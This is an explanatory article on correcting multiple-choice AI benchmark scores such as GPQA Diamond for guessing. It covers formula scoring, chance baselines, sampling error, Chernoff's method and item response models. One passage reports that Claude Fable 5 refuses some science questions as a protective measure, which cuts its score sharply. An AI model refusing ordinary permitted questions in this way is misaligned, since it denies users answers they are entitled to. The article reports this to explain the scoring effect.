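# Correcting for guessing when multiple-choice scores are used to claim expert-level AI capability

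## What a multiple-choice score contains

Anyone who takes a multiple-choice test, person or machine, will get some questions right without knowing the answers. Correcting for guessing means estimating how much of a score arose that way. The correction matters in AI because people often call a system "expert-level" when it matches or beats specialists on such a test. The usual example is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each question has four options, so blind guessing yields 25% on average. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the leaderboard with 96.5% on the *GPQA Diamond* page of OpenRouter, a company that passes users' requests on to many providers' models. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access.

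### The parts of a score

A score of 96.5% means about 191 answers matched the key, and an answer can match for several reasons. The model may know the answer or work it out. It may have partial knowledge, enough to rule out two of the distractors (the wrong options) and guess between the remaining two, which is right half the time. It may pick up a cue in the options, such as more careful wording in the correct one. It may guess blindly and be lucky. Or the key may be wrong, and the model's mistake may happen to match it.

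Different mixtures of knowledge, partial knowledge and guessing can produce the same total. On a test of 100 four-option questions, someone who knows 40 answers, can narrow 20 questions to two options and guesses blindly at the other 40 should get 40 + 10 + 10 = 60 right. Someone who knows 47 answers and guesses blindly at the other 53 should also get about 60. The "known" answers can include some remembered from the test itself. OpenRouter warns that some of the questions may eventually turn up in training data, and a correct answer earns the same credit whether it was remembered or worked out.

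Errors in the answer key, by contrast, mostly lower scores. On a question with a wrong key, a test-taker who knows the subject scores zero, while a blind guesser still gets the mark a quarter of the time. *From Small to Large* (2026) estimated the size of this effect on a set of medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 judged the keys of 612 questions, most of which leading models disagreed on or all twelve tested models missed. A second AI reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every complaint, and 125 survived. Removing those questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. The 612 questions were far from a random sample, so 125 out of 612 is not an error rate for the whole test. No clinician had checked the verdicts.

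Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong answer keys without reading the questions. They collected 114 models' answers to seven benchmarks and searched for questions on which stronger models agree with the key less often than weaker ones do. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong key. This result is little evidence about GPQA Diamond, one of the seven benchmarks, because Land and Bikel assumed its keys were correct when they computed their precision. Only domain experts could have checked those keys. Wrong keys matter more as scores rise. The leading model is only seven questions short of a perfect score, and wrong keys could account for all seven.

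### Number-right scoring

All the scores above are number-right scores, meaning the share of questions answered correctly, with no penalty for wrong answers. Their appeal is mostly practical, since a program can compare a letter with a key at almost no cost and get the same result every time. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), a newsletter from a research group that tracks AI progress, lists easy grading among the usual features of reasoning benchmarks, along with text-only tasks that expert humans can finish in several hours. Written answers need a judge, so *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand sensor readings from industrial robots, has three language models grade each one and takes the median.

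Under number-right scoring, a blank earns the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an extreme case. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refuses some science questions as a protective measure. When the evaluator Vals AI passed those questions to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the pair scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond. When Vals AI counted the refusals as failures, the score fell to 55.56%. Neither score measures what Fable 5 knows, because the first includes another model's answers and the second counts refusals as if the model didn't know the answer. The 37.6-point drop means Fable 5 must have refused at least that share of the questions, and blind guesses on them would have added at least nine points on average.

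A model can also lose marks for answers it did give. Epoch AI gives no credit on GPQA Diamond unless the response contains the answer in a prescribed form, so three older models (Yi-34B-Chat and two small Mistral models) scored between 13% and 15%, well below blind guessing. When *The Metanym Game* (2026) rescored its GPQA Diamond runs to count only explicit final answers, the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 80.81% to 77.27%. Such grading faults are especially hard to find. As *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) points out, a reviewer can spot ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key by reading the question, but has to read the models' responses to catch bad grading.

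### How the scoring rule sets the chance baseline

The chance baseline is the score that blind guessing would earn on average. It depends on the number of options and on how the test awards credit.

| Format | Credit | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| One answer from four options (GPQA Diamond) | All or nothing | 1/4 |
| One answer from ten options (MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test) | All or nothing | 1/10 |
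| Any subset of five statements | All or nothing | 1/32 |
| True or false for each of four statements (*FactoryBench*) | A quarter of a mark per statement | 1/2 |
| Four items to put in order (*FactoryBench*) | A quarter of a mark per item in the right place | 1/4 |

The baseline is 1/32 because each of the five statements is either in the chosen subset or out of it, which makes 2⁵ = 32 possible answers, only one of them correct. Partial credit raises the guessing baseline. On a *FactoryBench* multi-select question with four statements, a blind guesser gets each true-or-false judgement right half the time, so it earns half the marks on average. With all-or-nothing credit, the baseline would be 1/16. A raw score of 50% is therefore no better than chance on the partial-credit version, respectable on a four-option question and very good on the all-or-nothing version. *FactoryBench* puts its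 structured formats on one scale by computing (score − chance)/(1 − chance) before it averages them.

These baselines assume a guesser who picks uniformly at random. A guesser can do better if the answer key is uneven, for instance by always choosing C when C is correct most often. In the shuffled version of GPQA Diamond that *The Metanym Game* used, the four letters were correct 48, 51, 47 and 52 times, so a model that always gave the most common correct letter would have scored 26.3%, barely above the 25% expected by chance.

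The assumption of uniform guessing is less safe for numerical questions, where even a simple forecast can do much better than a uniform guess. One type of *FactoryBench* question asks for the future path of a robot signal and accepts answers within a margin. *FactoryBench* sets the margin so that a uniform guess would earn 1/4. A plain linear regression still scored 37.2% after the chance correction, probably because such signals change slowly and continuing the recent trend often gives an answer within the margin.

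### Sampling error and the best of many runs

The 198 questions are a sample of those their writers could have asked, and another 198 of the same kind would produce a somewhat different score. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 198 questions, that is 3.1 points for a blind guesser at 25%, 3.4 points at 65% and 1.4 points at 96%. A 95% confidence interval around 191 right answers runs from about 93% to 98%. The top two scores on OpenRouter's leaderboard, 96.5% and 95.6%, are about two questions apart, so the test now gives little evidence about which of the leading models is better. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because performance has saturated, according to its *GPQA Diamond* page, last updated on 1 September 2026 with a top score of 95.45%.

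Averaging repeated runs of a test reduces the variation between runs, but not the error that comes from which questions happened to be on the test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. Epoch AI runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond, but its standard errors were still around 2 to 3 points for models released between 2023 and 2025, which scored lower than today's leaders.

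Epoch AI used those runs to check whether developers inflate their results, and found no significant difference for any of the eight models it compared. Such a check would catch only large exaggerations. Seven of the eight scores that Epoch compared with its own came from the developers, and six of those seven were higher than Epoch's, by up to 2.8 points. Prompts and settings can matter more than sampling error. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, and attributed the gap to differences in how the two ran the test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses GPQA Diamond as its running example of a benchmark that evaluators implement differently.

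Luck contributes more to a score when someone runs a test many times and reports the best result. Researchers often try dozens of prompts on a small test, then compare the best score with the average score of one random guesser. The fair comparison is with the best of an equal number of random guessers. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) introduced this baseline. Let $F(k)$ be the binomial probability that one guesser gets at most $k$ of $n$ questions right. The best of $t$ independent guessers gets at most $k$ right only if all of them do, which has probability $F(k)^t$, so the probability that the best gets exactly $k$ right is $F(k)^t - F(k-1)^t$. The expected best score is the average of $k/n$ weighted by these probabilities.

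On 100 two-option questions, a single guesser should score 50%, but the best of ten should score 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers for the best to reach 57.5%. Yauney and Mimno used the best guesser's expected score as a stricter baseline in 288 experiments with small language models. The best prompt beat the ordinary baseline, a single guesser's expected score, in 255 experiments and the stricter one in 199.

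For a test of GPQA Diamond's size and format, the same calculation gives about 30% for the best of ten random runs and about 33% for the best of a hundred. A weak model that scores 33% may therefore have shown no knowledge, depending on how many attempts its developer made. The score reported for non-experts with web access is within about a point of 33%, but it is an average rather than the best of many attempts, so the non-experts did show some knowledge. No realistic number of random runs would produce a score near 96%, so luck can account for only a small part of a frontier score.

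### Three meanings of "expert-level"

The most modest claim is that a model's average score on the test is higher than the specialists'. This depends on the expert norm, which is the measured score of a defined group of specialists on the same questions. The familiar norm for GPQA is 65%, but sources pair it with different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis lists it beside the 198 Diamond questions, while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives it for the full set of 448, rising to 74% after discounting questions that the experts recognised in retrospect as flawed.

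Diamond is a selection from those 448. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, it keeps only the questions that both expert annotators got right and most non-experts got wrong. If the filter worked as described, those same experts would score close to 100% on Diamond because of how the questions were chosen. That would be too high a norm, since the filter also keeps questions on which an expert guessed correctly, but 65% is probably too low. A clean comparison needs a score on the 198 questions from specialists who played no part in selecting them. Subtracting the 65% from a model's Diamond score to claim that it is "31 points above the experts" compares scores on two different tests.

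A stronger claim is that the model has the same knowledge as a specialist. Equal averages do not establish this, because two test-takers who each score 65% may agree on as few as 30% of the questions. This objection is much weaker when the model scores near the top of the scale. A specialist at 65% answers about 129 of the 198 questions correctly, and a model that misses only seven must also answer at least 122 of those correctly. It is still unclear how many of these shared answers rest on cues or memory, and whether the knowledge behind the rest extends to what a specialist knows outside the test.

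Most people take "expert-level" to mean that the model could do the specialist's job, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence for that. Epoch AI notes that tasks of real-world relevance don't often have short right-or-wrong answers, and a working scientist rarely gets a list of four possibilities with a guarantee that one is correct. In *FactoryBench*, the ranking on structured questions did not predict which model would do best at writing out a solution. Among six models, none newer than early 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 led on all three levels with structured answers. On the fourth level, where a model had to diagnose a fault or a bad setting and write out the remedy, it came fourth with 15.9%, behind GPT-5.1 at 21.5%. The answer format was not the only difference, because the fourth level also requires knowledge of manufacturers' repair procedures, but moving from a test to a real job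 also changes both the task and the format.

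## The algebra of correcting for guessing

A scorer can't tell whether a single right answer came from knowledge or luck, but can estimate the number of lucky answers from the number of wrong ones. Someone who guesses blindly among four options will be wrong three times out of four on average, so every three wrong answers suggest one lucky right answer, which the scorer can subtract. This is the idea behind the formula score, which testers have used since the early 1900s.

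### Deriving the formula score

The derivation starts from the know-or-guess model, in which a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly among all $k$ options. Suppose someone knows $x$ answers and guesses at $g$ other questions. On average $g/k$ of the guesses will be right and the rest wrong, so the numbers of right and wrong answers are

$$R = x + \frac{g}{k}, \qquad W = \frac{g(k-1)}{k}.$$

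The scorer sees only $R$ and $W$. But $W/(k-1)$ equals $g/k$, the number of lucky guesses, and subtracting it from $R$ leaves the number of known answers:

$$x = R - \frac{W}{k-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the formula score. A blank counts as neither right nor wrong.

*NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) gives an example with 50 five-option questions. The test-taker gets 25 right and 12 wrong and leaves 13 blank, so the formula score is 25 − 12/4 = 22. According to the guessing model, this person knew 22 answers and guessed at 15 questions, getting 3 right. Someone who guesses at all 40 questions of a four-option test should get 10 right and 30 wrong, for a formula score of 10 − 30/3 = 0.

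On average, the formula does not penalise guessing, though many people think it does. If the chance of answering a question correctly is $q$, answering it adds $q - (1-q)/(k-1)$ marks on average. That is zero when $q = 1/k$ and positive for any better chance, so a blind guesser breaks even and anyone who can rule out a distractor should answer. Right-minus-wrong scoring, one of three rules that *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods* compares for medical exams, does penalise guessing because it deducts a full mark for each wrong answer. Under this rule, a blind guess among five options loses 0.6 of a mark on average, and answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above one half.

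### Why the correction keeps the ranking

AI models usually answer every question on a benchmark. On a test of $n$ questions, $W$ is then $n - R$. Writing $a = R/n$ for accuracy, the formula score per question becomes

$$a - \frac{1-a}{k-1} = \frac{ka - 1}{k-1} = \frac{a - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

The last expression is chance-adjusted accuracy, so without blanks the two corrections are identical. The same quantity is also a straight line in $a$:

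$$\frac{k}{k-1}\,a - \frac{1}{k-1}.$$

For four options, the corrected accuracy is $\tfrac{4}{3}a - \tfrac{1}{3}$. The slope is positive and the same for every test-taker, so the correction cannot change how models rank, and tied models stay tied. Frary described this result as "fairly well known, though of little practical importance", because people nearly always leave some blanks under formula scoring. On AI benchmarks, however, models normally answer every question.

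The correction doesn't make a difference between two models more convincing either, because it multiplies both the gap and the standard errors by $k/(k-1)$. UK Government BEIS's *GPQA*, a page documenting an implementation of the test, reports that GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on the Diamond questions, with a standard error of 3.4 points. After correction, the score is 53.6%, with a standard error of 4.5 points.

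Any norm or pass mark has to be corrected in the same way as the model's score before the two are compared. A model that scores 71% on a four-option test has a corrected score of 61.3%, which looks worse than an uncorrected specialist norm of 65% even though the model beat the specialists.

### Blanks and unequal option counts

Correcting for guessing can change a ranking when models leave questions blank. Suppose model A answers all of 100 four-option questions and gets 70 right, while model B gets 68 right and 8 wrong and leaves 24 blank. Model A has more right answers, but model B has the higher formula score, 68 − 8/3 = 65.3 against 70 − 30/3 = 60. Guessing blindly on the 24 blanks would have added six right answers to model B's total on average, and with 74 right it would have led under both rules.

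Its formula score would still have been 65.3 on average, and this is no coincidence. Let $b$ be the number of blanks, so that $n = R + W + b$. Blind guesses at the blanks would raise the expected number of right answers to $R + b/k$. Applying the straight-line correction to that total gives

$$\frac{k}{k-1}\left(R + \frac{b}{k}\right) - \frac{n}{k-1} = R - \frac{W}{k-1}.$$

In Frary's example, blind guessing on the 13 blanks would raise the expected number of correct answers to 27.6, and 27.6 × 5/4 − 50/4 is again 22. A formula score therefore gives someone who left blanks the score they would have averaged by guessing blindly on those questions. This is fair only if they knew nothing about the questions they left blank. That assumption would be a poor one for Claude Fable 5's refusals, since the model may well know the answers.

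Rankings can also change when questions have different numbers of options. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models interpret films, stage performances, visual art and games. Its single-answer questions have four to eight options, so it corrects each question separately and then averages the scores. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer scores −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of options on that question. Under this rule, human experts score 90.98% and the best model scores 68.57%.

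The per-question rule alters how much each question counts. The difference between a right and a wrong answer is 4/3 of a mark on a four-option question but only 8/7 on an eight-option one. Take a test with 100 questions of each kind:

| | Right, four options | Right, eight options | Total right | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 50 | 120 | 102.9 |
| Model B | 60 | 61 | 121 | 102.1 |

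Model B has more right answers, but model A has the higher corrected score because the correction subtracts lucky guesses, which it estimates from the wrong answers. Model B's 40 wrong answers on four-option questions imply about 13 lucky guesses, while model A's 50 wrong answers on eight-option questions imply only about 7, since a right answer is harder to get by luck with eight options. The effect is small, so it can reverse only close rankings.

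Applying one average chance baseline for the whole test to overall accuracy avoids this reweighting. The corrected score is then a linear function of accuracy again and preserves the ranking, but it no longer estimates the number of known answers if a model guesses more on some kinds of question than on others.

Correcting for chance similarly reweights scores when a benchmark combines several formats. In *FactoryBench*, the correction makes one raw point count as two points where the chance baseline is 1/2, and as 4/3 of a point where it is 1/4. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) applies the same linear rescaling to how often a model's evaluations agree with its own answers. A raw agreement of 60% becomes 20% with two possible judgements and 50% with five options.

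### The corrected GPQA scores

Every GPQA Diamond question has four options, so the correction can change the scores but not their order. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out in November 2023.

| Test-taker | Accuracy | Chance-adjusted accuracy | Change in points |
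|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 95.1% | −1.2 |
| Specialists | 65% | 53.3% | −11.7 |
| GPT-4 | 39% | 18.7% | −20.3 |
| Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | 12.0% | −22.0 |
| Blind guesser | 25% | 0% | −25.0 |

The correction always lowers a score by $(1-a)/3$, a third of the share of wrong answers, so low scores fall the most and scores near 100% barely change. GPT-6 Astra loses about one point and the specialists lose almost twelve, so the correction widens the model's lead from 31.3 to 41.7 points.

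The correction changes ratios of scores a great deal when the scores are low. GPT-4's score of 39% is 60% of the specialists' score before the correction and 35% after it. GPT-4 scored 14 points above chance and the specialists scored 40 points above it, so GPT-4 had covered about a third of the distance from blind guessing to the specialist norm, which is a less flattering description than "60% of expert performance". Ratios of error rates don't change, because the correction multiplies every error rate by 4/3. GPT-6 Astra's error rate is about a tenth of the specialists' both before and after the correction.

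The choice of expert baseline matters almost as much as the correction. OpenAI puts the baseline at 70%, and UK Government BEIS at 69.7%. A baseline of 70% becomes 60% after correction, which reduces GPT-6 Astra's corrected lead to 35.1 points and GPT-4's share of the specialists' score to 31%. No algebraic correction can fix a comparison in which the specialists and the model answered different sets of questions.

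### Partial knowledge and misinformation

The table's figure of 53.3% for the share of answers the specialists knew depends on the know-or-guess model. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that model's central assumption "usually totally implausible". People often know enough to rule out some of the options.

Frary gives the example of someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option questions but can rule out one distractor on each. Guessing among the remaining three should yield 5 right and 10 wrong answers, for a formula score of 5 − 10/3 = 1⅔. In general, someone who rules out $e$ of the $k$ options and guesses among the rest has an expected formula score of

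$$\frac{1}{k-e} - \frac{1}{k-1}\cdot\frac{k-e-1}{k-e} = \frac{e}{(k-1)(k-e)}$$

per question. With four options, ruling out one distractor is worth 1/9 of a mark and ruling out two is worth 1/3. Ruling out all three is worth a full mark, the same as knowing the answer.

Under these values, a middling score can reflect very different amounts of knowledge. A group of specialists would average 65% by knowing 53.3% of the answers and guessing blindly at the rest, or by knowing only 30% and narrowing every other question to two options before guessing. The non-experts' 34% is close to the 33.3% that someone would get by ruling out one distractor on every question without knowing any answers. The range is much narrower for GPT-6 Astra, which would have had to know 95.1% of the answers if it guessed blindly at the rest, and 92.6% if it narrowed every other question to two options.

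Misinformation works in the other direction. A test-taker who firmly believes a distractor gets no marks under number-right scoring and loses 1/(k − 1) of a mark under the formula, whereas a blind guesser would at least have been right sometimes. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing*, analysed six ways of answering and scoring multiple-choice questions and showed that misinformation always gives a lower expected score than complete ignorance. Someone with misinformation can therefore end up level with people who know less. On 100 four-option questions, these three test-takers should all get about 60 right:

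| Knows the answer | Narrows to two options | Guesses blindly | Believes a distractor | Expected number right | Expected formula score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 46.7 |
| 47 | 0 | 53 | 0 | 60.3 | 47 |
| 50 | 0 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 46.7 |

The formula correctly estimates how many answers the person in the middle row knows. It overestimates the number by almost seven for the person in the first row and underestimates it by about three for the person in the third. Without misinformation, a formula score is on average an upper limit on the number of answers a person knows outright, but with misinformation it may not be.

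Enough misinformation pushes a whole score below chance, and the correction then makes it negative. In tests by Fan and colleagues, GLM-4.5v scored −2.97% on static visual arts and −4.34% on game arts when given a transcript instead of the sound. Carefully written distractors could cause this by drawing weak models towards particular wrong answers. But the standard error was about 1.3 points for an overall score and must be larger for a single category, so these two scores may be bad luck. Fan and colleagues also found that many models tend to choose the first option. That would not explain the negative scores if correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, because always choosing the first option would then be right as often as guessing at random.

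A recent experiment allows a direct check of the know-or-guess model on AI systems. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took groups of questions that share a context, pooled all their options into one list and asked the model to assign an answer to each question. For QuALITY, a reading test based on long passages, a group had five questions and 20 options. A model that knows an answer should still find it in the longer list, but a model that reached it by rejecting three weak distractors now has many more options to reject. Eltahir and colleagues call the resulting loss of accuracy the "elimination credit".

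On QuALITY the loss ranged from 3 points for the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to 24 points for two of the weakest. Part of this loss is unrelated to partial knowledge, since a blind guesser would also fall from 25% to 5%. The formula score can separate this part from the rest. Qwen2.5-7B, one of the models that lost 24 points, scored 70.4% on the ordinary version, so under know-or-guess it knew 60.5% of the answers and should have scored at least that on the pooled version. It scored 46.7%, so know-or-guess was badly wrong for this model. Know-or-guess was close enough for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which should have scored at least 94.0% and scored 92.3%. That shortfall is too small to interpret, because rebuilding the test with a different random seed could move scores by up to 3 points.

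When Eltahir and colleagues replaced the distractors with correct answers from other groups and kept the list the same length, every text model matched or beat its ordinary QuALITY score, so the longer list alone did not cause the drop. They ran all models with as little reasoning as the settings allowed, so these effects may differ in size for models that reason at length before answering.

Pooling can also reorder models, which the formula score cannot do on a fixed-option test with no blanks. On MMMU-Pro, a test with images and ten options per question, pooling moved InternVL3-8B from fourth of nine models to last. A linear correction gives two models with equal accuracy the same estimate of knowledge, even if one depended much more on eliminating distractors.

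### Recognising an answer and producing one

Frary warns against reading a score corrected for guessing as an estimate of what the test-taker would have got on a fill-in-the-blank test. The name "correction for guessing" suggests that reading, and he calls the name a severe misnomer. According to Frary, early critics complained that multiple-choice scores were too high compared with short-answer scores, and testers adopted the formula partly because it brought the two closer together.

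One reason for the warning is partial knowledge, since ruling out a distractor earns marks under the formula but may earn nothing when the answer has to be written. The other is that people can recognise answers they could not have produced. Frary illustrates this with a list of 1,000 words. If someone correctly writes 85 of 100 words drawn at random from the list, we can reasonably estimate that they can spell about 850 of the 1,000. If the test instead offers several spellings of each word, scores will tend to rise, and they will stay too high after the correction by an amount that can't be predicted from theory. An AI model's free-response accuracy also has to be measured by experiment, so 95.1% is not an estimate of what GPT-6 Astra would score on GPQA Diamond without the options.

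### The dispute over reliability

The formula removes the average gain from guessing but not the variation due to luck. Foley (2016), in *Getting Lucky*, calculated that a blind guesser on a test of 100 four-option questions will get 30 or more right about 15% of the time. A guesser who does this gets a formula score of at least 6.7 despite knowing nothing.

For decades, researchers on educational testing disagreed about whether formula scoring makes tests more reliable, meaning that people would come out in a similar order if they took an equivalent test again. Formula scoring cannot improve reliability if everyone answers every question, because the order is the same under both rules. The dispute is about tests where people are asked not to guess blindly. Leaving a question blank avoids the random variation that a blind guess adds to a formula score. The guess adds zero on average, with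 a variance of 1/(k − 1). If the test-taker in Frary's example had guessed at the 13 blanks, the expected score would have stayed at 22, but the guesses would have added random variation with a standard deviation of about 1.8 marks.

Lord (1962), in *Formula Scoring and Validity*, found that scores usually correlate almost as well with what they should predict when formula scoring is dropped. The loss could look larger when he expressed it as the number of questions a tester could save. Lord later argued for formula scoring without assuming know-or-guess. As *A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* summarises it, the formula score is more reliable than the number-right score if people leave blank only the questions on which they would otherwise have guessed completely at random.

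It is doubtful that people behave that way. In Frary's account of the research, Cross and Frary (1977) found that people did better than chance on questions they had first left blank, and that the marks they had lost by leaving blanks were related to personality. Angoff and Schrader (1984) concluded from large samples that people did no better than chance on such questions, but Albanese (1986) reanalysed their data and disagreed about one phase of the study. When people leave questions blank despite partial knowledge, the formula score partly measures their caution.

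Later studies of medical students disagree about which scoring method is more reliable. *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training* reports reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.82 on two tests under number-right scoring, and 0.73 and 0.77 under formula scoring. *The don't know option in progress testing* reports lower reliability under number-right scoring, but also finds that a "don't know" option makes the test a less valid measure of knowledge. It describes the choice as one between bias and random error. Frary judged both the benefits and the harms of formula scoring to be generally minimal. For AI models, the choice between scoring methods matters only when a test lets them abstain, as in *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), where one of the prompts gives the formula score's exact scoring rule.

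### Chernoff's alternative

Chernoff (1962), in *The Scoring of Multiple Choice Questionnaires*, treated guessing as an estimation problem. Each person has a hidden value for a question, one if they know the answer and zero if they don't, and the score should be the estimate of that value with the smallest mean squared error. Let $p$ be the proportion of the population that answers correctly and $\lambda$ the proportion that knows the answer. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses blindly among $r$ options, then $p = \lambda + (1-\lambda)/r$, which a scorer can solve for $\lambda$. A wrong answer then scores zero and a right answer scores $\lambda/p$, the probability that someone who answered correctly knew the answer.

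On a four-option question that 65% of people get right, $\lambda$ is 0.533 and Chernoff's score for a right answer is 0.82. If only 34% get it right, $\lambda$ is 0.12 and the score for a right answer is 0.35, because most of the people who got it right were guessing. On the first question, the mean squared error is 0.096 for Chernoff's score, 0.117 for number-right scoring and 0.156 for the formula score. The formula score has the largest error because it gives full credit for a lucky guess and a negative mark for an unlucky one.

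Over a whole test, the formula score is much more accurate than that comparison suggests, because its errors go in both directions and partly cancel, while the errors in number-right scoring always go in the same direction. On 198 such questions, someone with average knowledge would get about 23 marks too many under number-right scoring, while the formula score would typically be five or six marks too high or too low.

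Chernoff acknowledged that his method runs into fundamental difficulties when a scorer wants one total for many questions. If the population gets 65% right on every question, a person who answers all of them correctly scores only 82%, because the method discounts each right answer for luck as much as it would for an average person. A perfect record is strong evidence against luck, but the method ignores it by scoring each question separately. The score also depends on who is in the population. Applying the method to AI models would mean choosing a set of models to compare, and adding a few strong ones would raise the value of every right answer for all the others.

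## Item response models and the guessing parameter

Chernoff's method gives the same credit for a right answer to a question, whoever gave it. Item response theory, a family of statistical models that large testing programmes have used for decades, improves on this by estimating each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty from the whole table of answers. Luck is a likely explanation when someone who missed most of the easy questions gets a very hard one right, but someone who missed almost nothing probably knew the answer. These models can also estimate from the data how often very weak test-takers get each question right, so nobody has to assume the rate is 1/k.

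### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The simplest version, the one-parameter model, gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of a right answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(\theta-b))}.$$

A test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. One unit above the difficulty, the chance is 73%, and one unit below, it is 27%. The scale has no natural zero, so testers usually set the average ability in their sample to zero. A language model with an ability of 1 is then one unit above the average of the language models in that sample.

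The two-parameter model adds a discrimination parameter, a, for each question, which multiplies θ − b. The higher a is, the more steeply the chance of success rises with ability, and the more sharply the question separates strong from weak test-takers. A test-taker whose ability is one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance of success if a = 2 but only 62% if a = 0.5. If a is negative, stronger test-takers do worse, which is the pattern Land and Bikel used to find wrong answer keys.

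In both models the chance of success falls towards zero as ability falls. That makes sense for written answers, but someone who knows nothing still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. Van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, credits Birnbaum (1968) with the three-parameter model, which adds a floor:

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+\exp(-a(\theta-b))}.$$

The new term c is the guessing parameter. For a very weak test-taker, the fraction approaches zero and P approaches c, while for a very strong one P approaches 1. The difficulty b is now the ability at which P is (1 + c)/2, halfway between c and 1, instead of one half. The US national school assessment, NAEP, uses this model for multiple-choice questions, according to AIR's *Three Parameter Logistic Model*.

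With c = 1/k, the three-parameter model is a version of know-or-guess. If L is the two-parameter probability, 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))), then the probability of a correct answer is P = L + (1 − L)c, so the test-taker knows the answer with probability L and otherwise guesses with success rate c. Solving for L gives (P − c)/(1 − c), which is chance-adjusted accuracy for a single question. Unlike basic know-or-guess, the three-parameter model makes L depend on both the person and the question, and allows c to differ from 1/k.

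### What guessing does to one question

Suppose 62.5% of a group of equally able test-takers correctly answer a question with a = 1. If c = 0.25, their ability θ equals the question's difficulty b, because P = 0.25 + 0.75/2 = 0.625 when θ = b. If c = 0, their ability must be ln(0.625/0.375) = 0.51 units above b. Ignoring guessing by setting c = 0 when it is really 0.25 would therefore overestimate the group's ability by about half a unit.

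Guessing also makes each answer less informative. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, which compares how fast P changes with ability to how much a single answer varies by chance:

$$I = \frac{(dP/d\theta)^2}{P(1-P)}.$$

At θ = b, the slope of P is a(1 − c)/4. With a = 1 and no guessing, the slope is 0.25 and P is 0.5, so the information is 0.0625/0.25 = 0.25. With c = 0.25, the slope is 0.1875 and P is 0.625, so the information is 0.0352/0.2344 = 0.15. Information adds up over questions, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one over the square root of the total. If every question's difficulty matches the test-taker's ability, 198 questions without guessing are as precise as 330 four-option questions.

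The fraction of information that survives guessing is (P − c)/P, so weak test-takers lose the most:

| Ability minus difficulty | P with c = 0.25 | Information without guessing | Information with c = 0.25 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 34% | 0.105 | 0.028 | 74% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.250 | 0.150 | 40% |
| +2 | 91% | 0.105 | 0.076 | 27% |

Guessing also changes how much a right answer counts towards the ability estimate. In the two-parameter model, a right answer counts in proportion to a, however hard the question is, while in the three-parameter model it counts in proportion to aL/P. Under know-or-guess, L/P is the probability that a test-taker of this ability who answered correctly knew the answer. Chernoff used the same ratio but calculated it for the whole population. With c = 0.25, a right answer counts for 0.97a on a question two units below the test-taker's ability and 0.35a on one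 two units above it. The ratio approaches 1 as ability rises, so a near-perfect record is no longer marked down for lucky guesses that it almost certainly didn't include.

Two test-takers with equal accuracy can therefore receive different ability estimates. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Two language models each answered 83.3% of the questions correctly, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on harder questions, which Li and colleagues treat as strong evidence of ability. Those questions received more weight because they also had higher discrimination. If every question had the same discrimination, the guessing parameter would instead reduce the credit for right answers on hard questions, because those answers are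 more likely to be lucky.

### Why c is hard to estimate

Researchers can estimate the floor, c, directly only from test-takers who are too weak to know the answer. Suppose ten people in a sample are that weak and the true floor is 0.25. The proportion of them who answer correctly has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so it is weak evidence about whether the floor is 0.1 or 0.4. With a hundred such people, the standard error is still more than 4 points. Language models that score 96% on GPQA Diamond provide almost no information about c on that test, however many a researcher adds.

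Difficulty can also absorb part of the guessing parameter. Maris and Bechger (2009), in *On interpreting the model parameters for the three parameter logistic model*, showed that when all questions have the same discrimination, the data cannot separate ability, difficulty and guessing. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Take a = 1 and write t for exp(θ) and d for exp(b), so that

$$P = \frac{t + cd}{t + d}.$$

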